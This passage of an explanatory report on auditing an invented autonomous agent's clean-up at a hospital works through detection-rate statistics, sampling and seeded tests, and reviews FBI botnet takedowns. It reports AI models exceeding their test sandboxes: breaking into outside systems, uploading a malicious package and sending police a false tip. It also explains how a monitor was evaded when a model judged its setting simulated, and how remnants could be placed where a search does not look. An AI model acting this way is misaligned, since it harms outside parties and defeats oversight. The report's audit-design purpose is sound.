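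The rule is simpler in odds. A clean search multiplies the odds that something was left behind by 1 − s, where s is the search's detection rate. A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so a clean search with a 90% detection rate lowers the odds to 1 to 190. The same calculation works for a quiet observation window, with 1 − s replaced by the chance that anything left behind would have stayed silent throughout the window.

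### Where a prior could come from

The trial runs are probably the best source for a starting estimate, because they used the same agent. If it left a harmful remnant on 20 of 4,000 visits to the copied computers, 0.5% is reasonable for an ordinary machine. The auditor should then use judgement to decide how far to raise that figure, because on the real night the agent created jobs that its manifest did not allow.

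Published incidents are of limited use for this calculation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Nobody knows how many uneventful runs took place, so the list can't show how often such incidents occur. None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, but an agent that succeeded in doing so would be less likely to be listed.

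The rates that do exist differ so much that they could support either a high or a low prior. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, about one in 12. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports break-ins to outside systems in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. The institute had deliberately given its models internet access, whereas Anthropic's were supposed to have none. Neither figure counts remnants.

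The security company might argue for 1%. A sceptic might start at 30%, reasoning that an agent that broke its manifest once has probably done so elsewhere.

| Prior | After a clean search at 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the company) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 30% (the sceptic) | 18% | 4.1% | 0.4% |

Even the best search in the table leaves the sceptic above the server's threshold of 0.2%. The two readers can agree about the search and still disagree about whether to rebuild. The auditor can't settle that by picking a prior for them, but can report the factor 1 − s, which is the same for both and which each can apply to their own starting odds. Most of the auditor's effort should therefore go into measuring s.

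### Seeded tests

A seeded test measures the detection rate by counting how many planted canaries the investigators find. The auditor should plant them or hire someone other than the investigators to do it. The security company shouldn't plant them either, because it could choose canaries that are easy to find and would have a new chance to hide something of its own.

The test could run like this:

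1. The auditor draws computers at random, writes a list of what goes where, and enters the list's hash in the tamper-evident log.
2. The planter installs the canaries after the intervention and before the search, with dates from the night of the run. The canaries differ in name, size and method, so that finding one does not give away the rest.
3. The auditor removes the planter's logins from the investigators' copy of the login records.
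4. The investigators search without knowing how many canaries there are. If they knew there were 30, they might stop at the thirtieth.
5. They hand in their findings before the auditor opens the list.
6. The planter removes every canary and checks it off. A forgotten canary would be a remnant too.

If the investigators find 30 of 30, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above about 90%. If the true rate is s, the chance of finding all 30 is s^30, which is 5% when s = 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.905. A search with a lower rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. One miss in 30 lowers the figure to about 85%. To support 99%, the investigators would have to find 299 of 299.

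The result also applies only to the kind of canary tested, so testing each of the eight kinds of place in the earlier table, from start-up entries to agents' files, would take 240 canaries.

How much a search detects also depends on the conditions. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a blood test for the cattle disease that detected 83% of infections under experimental conditions but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia gave 75–80%, and the report used 80% for planning. If the hospital's search also detected only 59%, a clean result would lower a 5% prior to 2.1% instead of 0.9%. So the canaries belong on the hospital's real computers, among their usual clutter, and the investigators should search those computers with the same tools and in the same time as the others.

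### Sampling a fleet

Copying and examining the memory and disk of all 4,000 computers would take 16,000 hours at four hours each. The auditor can instead ask for a deep search of a random sample, drawn after 04:00 so that the agent could not have known which computers to avoid.

Let p be the share of computers with a remnant. The chance that a randomly chosen computer has one and the search finds it is ps, so the chance of finding nothing there is 1 − ps. For n computers, the chance of finding nothing at all is (1 − ps)^n. The auditor wants this to be at most 5%:

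(1 − ps)^n ≤ 0.05
n × ln(1 − ps) ≤ ln(0.05)
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The sign turns round in the last line because ln(1 − ps) is negative.

For p = 1%, a perfect search must cover 299 computers. A search with a 60% detection rate must cover 498, which takes about 2,000 hours. Animal-health surveys use the same arithmetic. The cattle-disease report assumed that 3.5% of herds were infected and that the test detected 80% of them. It calculated a sample of 106 herds, the same number the formula gives.

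The formula is for a fleet of unlimited size. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve* uses a method that accounts for a limited population. At the hospital, where 1% of the fleet is 40 computers, correcting for fleet size lowers the two figures only to 288 and about 480.

A clean sample of 498 lets the auditor say that remnants on 1% or more of the computers would probably have been found. NAPPO, the North American plant-health body, likewise tells inspectors that a clean sample shows only that a pest is rarer than a specified level. The hospital could have thirty infected computers and still get this result. The 95% confidence also does not mean a 95% chance that the fleet is clean. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* separates methods that aim for a chosen probability of freedom from disease, which need a prior, from methods that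 aim for a chosen chance of detecting disease. The formula above is the second kind.

The 12 computers with the scheduled job were 0.3% of the fleet, so even a perfect search of 299 random computers would have had a 39% chance of including none of them. The hospital found them by searching the job lists of every computer instead.

Random sampling is unlikely to find a backdoor on a single chosen machine. If the agent left one on the update server, a random sample of 299 computers has a 7.5% chance of including that server. With p at one in 4,000, the formula gives a sample size of almost 12,000, three times as many computers as the hospital owns. The correct figure is 3,800 of the 4,000, which gives a 95% chance of finding the backdoor if the search never misses one. If the search detects only 60% of backdoors, checking every computer gives a 60% chance. Anyone who plants a backdoor deliberately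 will choose a valuable machine, so the investigators should search every server that controls or supplies others and use sampling only for ordinary computers.

The sample also has to match the claim. Laptops had 11 of the 12 jobs, but if the hospital has 500 laptops, a random sample of 299 computers will include only about 37 of them, too few to say much about laptops. Lane, Cannon and colleagues (2019) address a similar problem with shipments of different kinds of plants in *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments*. The auditor can draw a separate sample from each type of machine. Searching a few whole wards would save walking, but remnants may cluster in the wards that nobody chose. *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation* calculated that about 300 birds would be enough to detect infection if one bird in 100 had it,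 but collected the equivalent of 1,000 from each shed, partly because infections might cluster. The conclusion can't cover computers that nobody could search, such as laptops at staff members' homes. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a survey of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, left unsampled districts out of its calculations for this reason.

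### Two searches with the same blind spot

One clean search leaves a 0.5% chance that the update server still holds a remnant, so the hospital might order a second. If each search has a 90% detection rate and their mistakes are independent, both miss a remnant only 1% of the time. A second clean result would then lower the chance to about 0.05%, well below the 0.2% threshold.

But suppose both searches read the disk through the same firmware, and 8% of remnants are invisible that way. Each search still finds 90% of remnants, missing those 8% and another 2% by chance. The second search can find most of what the first missed by chance but none of the invisible remnants, so together they find only about 92%. The chance of a remnant falls from 0.52% to 0.42%, which even a hundred more searches of the same kind would hardly change, and the hospital still has to rebuild.

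A seeded test can show whether two searches share a blind spot. If each search finds 90 of the same 100 planted canaries and their mistakes are independent, they should have about one missed canary in common. If they have eight in common, they share a blind spot. The auditor can then replace one of them with a different kind of search, such as reading the firmware chip with an external device.

Fleet sampling has the same weakness. The figure of 498 computers is correct only if a search with s = 60% misses remnants independently on each machine. If the search instead always finds six of ten kinds of remnant and never finds the other four, and the agent left the same one kind on every affected computer, the chance of missing it could be 40% however many machines the investigators search.

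### Anthropic's search of its own test runs

Anthropic, the source of the figure of 141,006 runs, had a different problem, with its choice of what to search. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' intrusion, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for signs that a Claude model had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three break-ins, in six runs. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a closed network, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside test provider, had given them internet access.

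The earliest of the three dated from April. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. If the company had reviewed a tenth of the runs (it does not give the share), it would have had a 53% chance of reviewing none of the six.

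Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the activity, although in one case a model had got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. An auditor should therefore give little weight to the fact that no department at the hospital has complained. Within an hour, automatic defences at the public software store PyPI removed a malicious package that one of the models had uploaded, but 15 real systems had already installed it.

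Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. A week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside system.

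The fourth break-in was outside the reviewed set. Anthropic says that it had used an AI agent for the search to save time, and that the agent missed a group of records that also turned out to involve internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also describes a separate batch. Even a perfect review of all 141,006 runs would therefore have missed the break-in. The detection rate to use in Bayes' rule is the chance that the evidence is in the searched set, multiplied by the chance of finding it if it is there. If the set holds 80% of the relevant records, the rate can't exceed 80%, and canaries planted inside the set won't reveal the shortfall.

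Anthropic then ran a much wider search, over roughly 481 million records. A first stage selected 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding four of four is encouraging, but as a seeded test it would show, at 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is above about 47%. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the scan, so the test was not blind, and all four came from the same provider's tests. A break-in that left none of the first stage's signs would be among the roughly 472 million records that Claude never reviewed. Random checks can't rule this out. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million of those records hides a break-in, a reviewer would have to read about three million of them without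 error and find none, and the result would still allow for more than 400 records that do.

The September finding also covered only incidents of "similar or worse severity". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, described cases that the company considers much less severe, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In one case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered this only on 28 September. The police system had marked the tip as spam. These cases do not contradict the September finding, but they show that it did not mean nothing else had happened.

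METR (2026) worded its own result more cautiously in August, saying that after an initial scan of its tests it currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This wording allows for a later discovery, but nobody can calculate how unlikely one is without knowing the scan's coverage and detection rate.

### Remnants designed to evade the search

A detection rate measured on one kind of behaviour can be far lower on another. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reads records after a run, on the break-ins. The monitor flagged about 50% of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during that model's attack, but only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the malicious package. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as permitted. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged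 about half of Mythos 5's actions.

Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to hide anything. Someone who wants to hide a remnant can study the search first and put it where the search doesn't look. Suppose that one in five harmful remnants on the update server would be hidden this way, and that the search finds 10% of those and 90% of the rest. The overall detection rate is then 74%, and a clean search lowers a 5% prior to 1.3% instead of 0.5%. It should also shift the auditor's concern towards evasive remnants, because the chance that a remnant is evasive rises from 20% before the search to 69% if the search has missed it.

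The auditor can partly measure this by giving the planter a full description of the search and asking for canaries that will escape it. The measured detection rate may still be too high, because a real intruder may be better at hiding things than the planter. If the investigators find 12 of 30 such canaries, the result shows only that the detection rate is probably above about 25%. At 25%, a clean search lowers the probability that something remains from 5% to 3.8%, and the hospital would do better to spend the money on rebuilding the server.

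## What earlier clean-up operations showed outsiders

The hospital's agent is invented, but people have been removing malware from strangers' computers for more than twenty years, sometimes with a court's permission. Their operations suggest how much of the scope, stop and no-remnant claims outsiders can check in practice.

### Worms that were meant to help

The closest precedents for an autonomous agent are programs that spread without permission and repaired the machines they reached. Welchia, a worm that appeared in August 2003, entered Windows computers through a flaw that the harmful worm Blaster was already using. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and looked for more computers. It removed itself if it ran when the computer's clock showed 2004.

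Analysts could find Welchia's end date in its code, which was good evidence about its design. But nobody had a list of the computers it had reached, and it might have kept running on a computer with the wrong date. Its scanning for new targets also produced enough traffic to disrupt networks, and no search for leftovers would have found that harm.

Linux.Wifatch, which became widely known in 2015, infected home routers and similar devices. It removed other malware, switched off a common remote-login service and left a message telling owners to change their passwords. It also contained backdoors that accepted only commands with its author's digital signature. Other attackers couldn't use them, but the author could give the program new work at any time. Even if the author meant well, it would have been false to claim that the operation had ended or that it had left nothing behind.

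### The warrant as a manifest

Governments have been more careful about permission. In April 2011 a US court allowed the authorities to replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, malware that stole passwords and financial data. The new servers sent infected computers a command that stopped Coreflood, but it started again whenever a computer restarted, so the servers had to repeat the command. The FBI asked computer owners for written consent to remove Coreflood altogether.

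In later operations, the FBI relied on search warrants instead of consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* explains that a judge must issue a warrant if sworn evidence shows probable cause, and that the warrant must specifically describe what officers may search and seize. (A botnet is a group of infected computers under one controller.) A federal rule lets one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts.

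Such a warrant is much like the hospital's action manifest. One attachment describes the target computers, another lists the permitted actions, and the warrant runs for a fixed period, often 14 days. But no separate program enforces it, and the computers' owners have not agreed to any of it. The warrant is the closest equivalent these operations have to an agreed list of lasting changes.

Much of the public evidence comes from the affidavit, the sworn statement in which an agent asks for the warrant. It deserves more weight than a press release, because an agent who lies in it commits a crime. But agents write affidavits before they act, so an affidavit is evidence only of the plan. The agents in the four cases below also told the court that they had not included everything they knew, so an auditor can't rule out a step just because the affidavit doesn't mention it.

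### Deleting one named file

In early 2021, attackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email, to plant web shells, which are small files that let an outsider send commands to a server. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) made the FBI's plan public. Agents would enter each web shell's password, copy the file as evidence, and send a command through the web shell to delete it. The affidavit includes an example of the command with the file's name removed, but readers can see that it deletes a single file.

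This operation had the tightest scope of any described here. The warrant listed every web shell by its address and gave the FBI 14 days from 9 April. It forbade agents to copy anything else or alter how the servers worked. The FBI had tested the command on its own server, where the command deleted the web shell and affected nothing else. The FBI had also briefed an outside expert, but the affidavit does not name the expert or describe any test by the expert.

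Outsiders who already knew the web shells' addresses could have checked part of the result by repeating, after the operation, a public scan that had found web shells still in place on 31 March. No other outsiders could do this, because the government blacked out the addresses and the number of web shells. A repeat scan would also have shown only whether the web shells were gone. The warrant did not allow the FBI to patch the flaw or remove other malware that attackers had installed through the web shells, so a server could pass the scan and still be compromised.

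### Disabling malware without removing it

*Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant* (Forry, 2023) is an FBI agent's request for permission to act against Snake, a spying program run by Russia's security service, the FSB. The warrant covered eight computers at 19 internet addresses. The FBI had built a tool called PERSEUS that imitated another infected computer. Snake replied to PERSEUS's greeting in a way that no legitimate program would, so the FBI could confirm each infection over the internet before acting. PERSEUS would then send some of Snake's own commands, which made Snake shut down and overwrite vital parts of itself.

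Any parts that the commands did not overwrite would have stayed on the disk. The FBI could have sent the greeting again to see whether Snake still replied, although Forry does not mention a plan to do so. The lack of a reply would not have shown that the attackers were locked out. Alongside Snake, they often installed a program that recorded keystrokes, and Forry explains that they could use stolen passwords to reinstall Snake after an owner had removed it. The owners therefore had to change their passwords too. The FBI planned to give each owner detailed information about the Snake program it had disabled.

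In August 2023 the FBI took on a much larger target, Qakbot, which had infected about 700,000 computers worldwide, some 200,000 of them in the United States. The affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) describes a plan with four steps:

1. Identify the infected computers that Qakbot's controllers used to pass messages to the rest.
2. Replace part of Qakbot on those computers with a module written by the FBI. The module contained a new encryption key, which locked the controllers out.
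3. Tell those computers to send their traffic to an FBI server.
4. When other infected computers made contact, which they did every one to four minutes, tell them to download a second FBI file, the "Qakbot Uninstaller".

The FBI added software to strangers' computers as well as disabling some, so the claim that nothing was left behind needs more evidence here than in the Exchange case. The public affidavit gives no date or procedure for removing the FBI's module. The uninstaller may have removed it, since the computers that relayed messages were also infected, but the affidavit doesn't say so. It also doesn't state that the uninstaller deleted Qakbot's files. It describes a program that would "untether" computers from the botnet and leave in place any other malware that Qakbot had installed.

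The FBI said it had extensively tested both files and reviewed their source code, but it was checking its own work. The warrant also could not set limits for the whole operation, because fewer than a third of the infected computers were in the United States.

### Counting commands instead of clean computers

According to the FBI, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used the PlugX malware to steal files. The version in this case spread through USB devices and received commands from a server at one fixed address. French police gained access to that server. PlugX already had a self-delete command, so the FBI could clean US computers without installing its own program.

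The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* (2024) lists the steps that follow when PlugX receives the command to delete itself. PlugX deletes the files it has created and the registry entries that start it, writes a temporary script, and shuts down. The script then deletes the PlugX program, its folder and finally itself. None of the other affidavits here explains as carefully what happens to the clean-up's own files. An investigator could run the command on a test computer and confirm every step.

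The affidavit is also unusual because it supports a ninth warrant. The FBI had been sending the command since late August 2024, so the agent could report results as well as plans. By 17 December, the FBI had sent the command to thousands of internet addresses, and the agent reported "a consistent rate of disinfection".

That figure counts addresses that received a command, not computers confirmed clean. Many computers in an office can share an address, and a home computer's address can change from week to week. A computer that never contacts the server again may have deleted PlugX, or it may be switched off. The command's listed steps don't include cleaning USB devices, so an infected memory stick could bring PlugX back.

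The claim about scope also has a weak point. The FBI meant to clean only computers in the United States and identified them by their internet addresses, but the affidavit concedes that these reveal a location only "within limits". A computer in another country could have received the command if its traffic passed through an American address.

### The Moobot routers

In January 2024 the FBI cleaned a set of Ubiquiti routers in an operation it called Dying Ember. Criminals had installed malware called Moobot on routers whose owners had never changed the publicly known default password. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, then used Moobot to add its own files and turned the routers into a spying network.

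The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* describes how the FBI used Moobot itself to copy and delete stolen data and malicious files, changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management, and temporarily collected routing information that would expose any GRU attempt to interfere. Officials said that they had extensively tested the operation on the relevant routers, that it collected no content from legitimate users, and that it did not affect the routers' normal functions apart from blocking the GRU.

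However, a rule that blocks remote management shuts out the owner as well as the GRU, so an owner who managed a router from another building would have noticed. The announcement tells owners to reverse the rule from their local network or with a factory reset.

The claim that the operation ended depends partly on whether the FBI stopped collecting routing information. The announcement describes the collection as temporary but does not explain when or how the FBI switched it off, or which setting an owner could check to confirm this. Routing information can reveal a good deal about a household even without the content of messages.

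The announcement doesn't make clear whether the FBI deleted Moobot. It mentions only "stolen and malicious data and files", which might include Moobot. BleepingComputer reports that the FBI did delete it, after using it to delete the other files. The announcement also advises owners to do a factory reset to flush out malicious files. This is a sensible precaution, but it suggests that officials did not want owners to rely on the deletion alone.

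The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) attached a redacted warrant and affidavit to its original announcement. According to The Hacker News' *Cyber Espionage* (2024), the published affidavit does not specify the commands, and the number of US devices is blacked out. The announcement mentions hundreds of routers, while an FBI official quoted in it says more than a thousand in the United States and elsewhere. Outsiders would need the commands to test the scope claim on a router of the same model, and the number to tell whether the FBI changed more routers than it had planned to.

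### Operation Masquerade

The routers that the FBI changed with a fixed script in April 2026 were TP-Link models used in homes and small offices. The GRU had changed their DNS settings. DNS turns a website's name into a network address, and the servers that look up these addresses are called resolvers. The altered routers sent their queries to Russian resolvers, which gave selected targets false addresses for services such as Outlook's web mail. This let the GRU collect passwords and emails.

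Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, told CyberScoop that a router passes such a setting on to every device that joins its network (*Inside the FBI’s router takedown that cut off APT28’s ‘tremendous access’*). The attackers did not need malware, so security programs on people's computers had nothing to detect. For the same reason, those programs could not have shown owners what the FBI changed.

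According to the Justice Department, the FBI's commands were meant to collect evidence of the GRU's activity, make the routers obtain legitimate resolvers from their internet providers, and close the GRU's original way in. This summarises the scope clearly but does not list the commands. "Collect evidence" could cover a few settings or a large part of the router's log. Officials said that the operation did not collect legitimate users' content, but outsiders cannot tell from that statement what other information it did collect.

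Owners can check the second purpose themselves by opening the router's settings page to see which resolvers it uses, as the announcement advises. If the addresses belong to their internet provider, that part of the operation worked, though it may not have restored the router's original state. An owner who had chosen another resolver, perhaps one that blocks adult websites, would have lost that setting when the GRU changed it. The FBI's commands would then have given the router the provider's resolver instead.

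The third purpose of the commands, closing the GRU's way in, provides some indirect evidence that the operation stopped. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the FBI got in the same way as the GRU. If the commands closed that route, they closed it to the FBI as well. A security company could test this on a router that had received the commands. The test would not rule out another way in, such as a copied password, but the company and the router's owner would not have to trust the FBI for the result.

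Testing was stronger than in the earlier operations because MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US government, helped with testing and validation. Officials said the tests covered the affected routers' firmware and hardware. The announcement does not give the number of routers tested or the number of failures, if any. Those numbers matter because, as with the hospital's trial runs, a small test can easily miss a rare fault that could still cut off several households in a large operation.

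Leatherman described Masquerade as the fourth in a series of operations against Russian hackers' router networks, which began with VPNFilter in 2018. He said the FBI had moved from redirecting the attackers' web addresses to removing their tools from the routers and blocking their return. Each step protects the owner more but also adds changes to verify.

### What a factory reset can't prove

Officials described the changes in both router operations as reversible, and owners could undo them with a factory reset or through the router's settings page. This protects owners if a change causes trouble, but it is not evidence that the FBI made only the changes it described.

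Suppose an operator had secretly added an account to the router. A factory reset would probably delete that account along with everything else, so the statement that a reset undoes the operation would be true whether or not the account existed. The reset would also erase the settings that would have revealed the account. It can't recall data that somebody has already copied, and it normally doesn't replace altered firmware.

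A reset can also restore the original weakness. The U.S. Department of Justice warned that resetting a Ubiquiti router would bring back the default password that had let Moobot in and remove the FBI's protective firewall rule. Resetting a TP-Link router normally leaves the installed firmware in place, including any flaw the GRU used, and could undo the commands that blocked it. iTnews reports that most of the routers in that campaign were unpatched or no longer supported, so some owners had no update to install and needed a new router.

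An owner who wants both evidence and safety has to do things in the right order:

1. Disconnect the router from the internet.
2. Save a copy of its settings and logs from the local network.
3. Reset it and change the default password.
4. Install the latest firmware from a file downloaded over another connection.
5. Turn off remote management, then reconnect.
6. Compare the saved settings with the list of changes that the operator says it made.

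Outsiders can distinguish an operator's changes from other people's only if the operator has published a sufficiently detailed list of them. "Reset DNS settings" is specific enough to help them recognise a changed resolver, but "otherwise prevent" access is too vague to help them tell an FBI firewall rule from one that somebody else added.

### Cut off but still infected

The operation against Sality on 31 August 2026 left the malware on the infected machines. Sality, first seen in 2003, attaches itself to program files and spreads through shared folders and USB drives. One criminal controlled more than 15,000 infected machines. The machines passed instructions to one another, and each kept a list of others it could contact, called its peers, so there was no central server to seize.

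CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security company, working with the FBI and other authorities, used those lists. Every 40 minutes, an infected machine checks whether its peers still respond, and it gradually drops those that don't. Sality never verified who its peers were, so CrowdStrike could add its servers to the network and make infected machines replace the real peers on their lists with those servers. Firewalls prevented CrowdStrike from contacting most infected machines directly, so it changed their lists when they contacted its servers.

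This stopped new instructions from reaching the machines, but CrowdStrike says that malware already installed "remains active and should be removed". One such program, EggJagger, replaces a cryptocurrency address on the clipboard with one of the criminal's. It may go on diverting payments without new instructions. Sality itself can presumably still infect files, because nothing in the described operation disables that part of it.

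The defenders probably had no easy way to send a removal program. Sality checks digital signatures on the programs it receives, and only the criminal should have had the signing key. By contrast, the FBI had Qakbot's encryption keys.

The operation also made a lasting change, since infected machines now contact servers run by a private company, and CrowdStrike gives no date when this will end. CrowdStrike did publish one of the server addresses, so an organisation can tell that it has an infected machine if its records show traffic to that address. It also published rules for finding Sality in a computer's memory. Together, these give owners better tools for checking their own machines than they had in any of the other operations here. Owners can find out whether Sality is present, but not whether the defenders changed anything besides the peer lists.

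The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines, was working with internet providers to notify owners. So removal still depended on the owners, most of whom had not known their machines were infected.

Since then, authorities have gone back to deleting malware. In November 2026, US authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers with court permission, according to RTTNews' *Gootloader Malware That Infected Over 25000 Systems Worldwide Dismantled* (2026). Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that the wider international action cleaned 681 websites. An earlier action in June covered 14,971 websites infected with other malware, according to the Shadowserver Foundation. These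 totals measure the size of a clean-up, but a website's owner needs to know which files were deleted and whether anything else changed.

### Consent, notice and the power to search

The main objection to these operations is that nobody asked the computers' owners, who were victims rather than suspects, for permission. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the rule on multi-district warrants before it took effect in December 2016, partly because one warrant could reach a very large number of victims' computers. The judge hears only the government's side. The legal test concerns probable cause and a particular description of what will be searched or seized, so a judge can approve a warrant without any independent technical review of the commands.

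The government replies that asking owners first often fails. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had publicly warned owners for weeks before the Exchange operation. The agent expected most of the remaining victims to leave the web shells in place because they could not find them or lacked the skill to remove them. Forry argued that the FBI had too few Snake specialists to visit every computer at once, and that acting on one computer at a time would alert the attackers. Of seven US victims Forry describes, one refused to let the FBI monitor its computers and another refused to cooperate at all.

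The argument for intervening on an infected machine whose owner cannot be found is strong when the malware spreads, because the machine could otherwise go on harming others.

 It is a weaker reason for keeping the details from owners once the operation is over.

The FBI used search-and-seizure warrants to change computers. Forry's affidavit treats sending the commands that disable Snake as a seizure of stored information. Critics can fairly object that this stretches a power meant for collecting evidence. The government can answer that the warrants forbade agents to collect other content or make other changes. But outsiders can't confirm that agents obeyed those limits without a record of what they did.

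Computer owners usually received notice late. In the Exchange, Snake and Qakbot cases, the FBI asked to delay notice for up to thirty days because an early warning might let the attackers change their malware or destroy evidence. In the PlugX case, it asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, more than four months after the first warrant. By then, a computer cleaned in August might have lost the event records its owner needed to check the FBI's account.

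Some owners might also never receive notice. The FBI planned to email owners of Exchange servers whose contact details were in public registers. In the PlugX operation and both router operations, it sent notice through internet providers, who can match an IP address to a customer only if they have kept the right records. In the PlugX case, the provider was to pass on a copy of the warrant and a receipt. The owner could learn from these what the FBI had permission to do, but not necessarily when it sent the command or whether the command succeeded on that computer.

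### Who checked the results

Most of the checking took place before the operations, and the operator did most of it. The affidavits could not contain an audit of the finished work, because agents wrote them beforehand or, in the PlugX case, while the operation was under way. The department did not mention an independent forensic audit of the affected machines in its announcements on Moobot, Masquerade and Sality either.

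Outsiders could more easily check whether an operation had worked than how the operator had behaved. They could scan for web shells, look up a router's resolvers or watch for traffic to a known address, but these are all tests for the attacker's traces. To check the operator's conduct, they would have needed the exact commands, a baseline and a tamper-evident log.

| Operation | What it changed | Limits set beforehand | Public evidence | Who checked | What stayed unshown |
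|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia (2003) | Deleted Blaster and tried to install a patch | An end date in the code, but no permission | The program itself | Outside analysts | Which computers it reached, and whether it left them all |
| Coreflood (2011) | Stopped the malware, and removed it where owners agreed | A court order, and written consent for removal | Court papers | A judge, beforehand | Whether the malware stayed on other computers |
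| Linux.Wifatch (2015) | Removed other malware and closed remote login | None that bound its author | The program and its message to owners | Outside analysts | What its author did through the backdoors |
| Exchange web shells (2021) | Copied and deleted listed files | Listed addresses, 14 days | Affidavit with a sample command | The FBI, which also briefed an outside expert | The number of servers, and any other malware on them |
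| Snake (2023) | Overwrote vital parts of the malware | Eight named computers | Detailed affidavit | The FBI | What remained on the disks |
| Qakbot (2023) | Added an FBI module and an uninstaller | Infected US computers, 14 days | Affidavit | The FBI | When the FBI's module was removed, if it was |
| Moobot routers (2024) | Deleted files, blocked remote management, collected routing data | A warrant | Announcement and redacted affidavit | The FBI | The exact commands, and how the data collection ended |
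| PlugX (2024–25) | Made the malware delete itself | Infected US computers, renewable 14-day periods | Affidavit with each step and early results | The FBI | How many computers were clean afterwards |
| Masquerade (2026) | Reset DNS settings and closed the attackers' way in | Court authorisation for US routers | Announcement, and settings that owners can inspect | The FBI, with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory | The full effect on each router, and what evidence the FBI collected |
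| Sality (2026) | Replaced the malware's lists of peers | Not set out in the announcements | Technical account, a server address and detection rules | CrowdStrike and its partners | How many machines still have the malware, and when they will stop contacting CrowdStrike |

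## What an independent auditor needs

Outsiders who wanted to check the FBI's operations had little evidence beyond the FBI's own account. The hospital's auditor has far more, but much of it comes from the two parties whose conduct is being audited, so how much each item proves depends on who could have falsified it.

### Ranking the evidence

This table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

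| Evidence | Who could have falsified it | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own report | The agent, or anyone at the security company who edited the report | The statement that the agent removed Dunlin from 212 computers |
| The operator's logs | The company, and the agent if it could reach them | The company's record of what the model requested |
| The system owner's logs | The hospital's administrators, and the agent until an entry left the computer | The log store and the hourly lists of jobs |
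| Third-party records | The third party, or whoever supplied its data | The internet provider's traffic records |
| Tests the auditor runs | The auditor, or someone who prepared the machines beforehand | Trying the agent's old password |

A piece of evidence can deserve more or less trust than others of its kind. A log entry that counts against the company deserves more trust than the rest of its log, and the whole log is stronger evidence if outside witnesses store its root hashes. A test covers only the moment when the auditor runs it, so a password that fails on Thursday may have worked on Wednesday.

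An independent auditor may still have to rely on the operator's records. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the July intrusion, they had to request data from OpenAI because they could not take it directly from the company's systems. OpenAI attested that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. They could check the agents' actions at Hugging Face against Hugging Face's logs, but they had only OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning.

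### An assurance case for the hospital

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it, the objections to that evidence, and the doubt that remains after answering them. Engineers write assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants. The objections matter most, because a lot of evidence can look convincing even if it all shares the same weakness. The hospital should write the objections to the company's claims, since the company will tend to think of the ones it can answer.

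Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar method for AI companies, in which outside assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. A developer can avoid a difficult test by not making the claim it would check. This is less of a problem for the hospital because the claim that the agent acted only as described covers everything the agent did.

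Suppose the auditor writes the case 30 days after the hospital removed the last unwanted job. By then the hospital has rebuilt computer 2260 and the update server, and the search has found explanations for the changes on the other five suspicious computers. The three original claims are already false, so the auditor also tests a narrower version of each.

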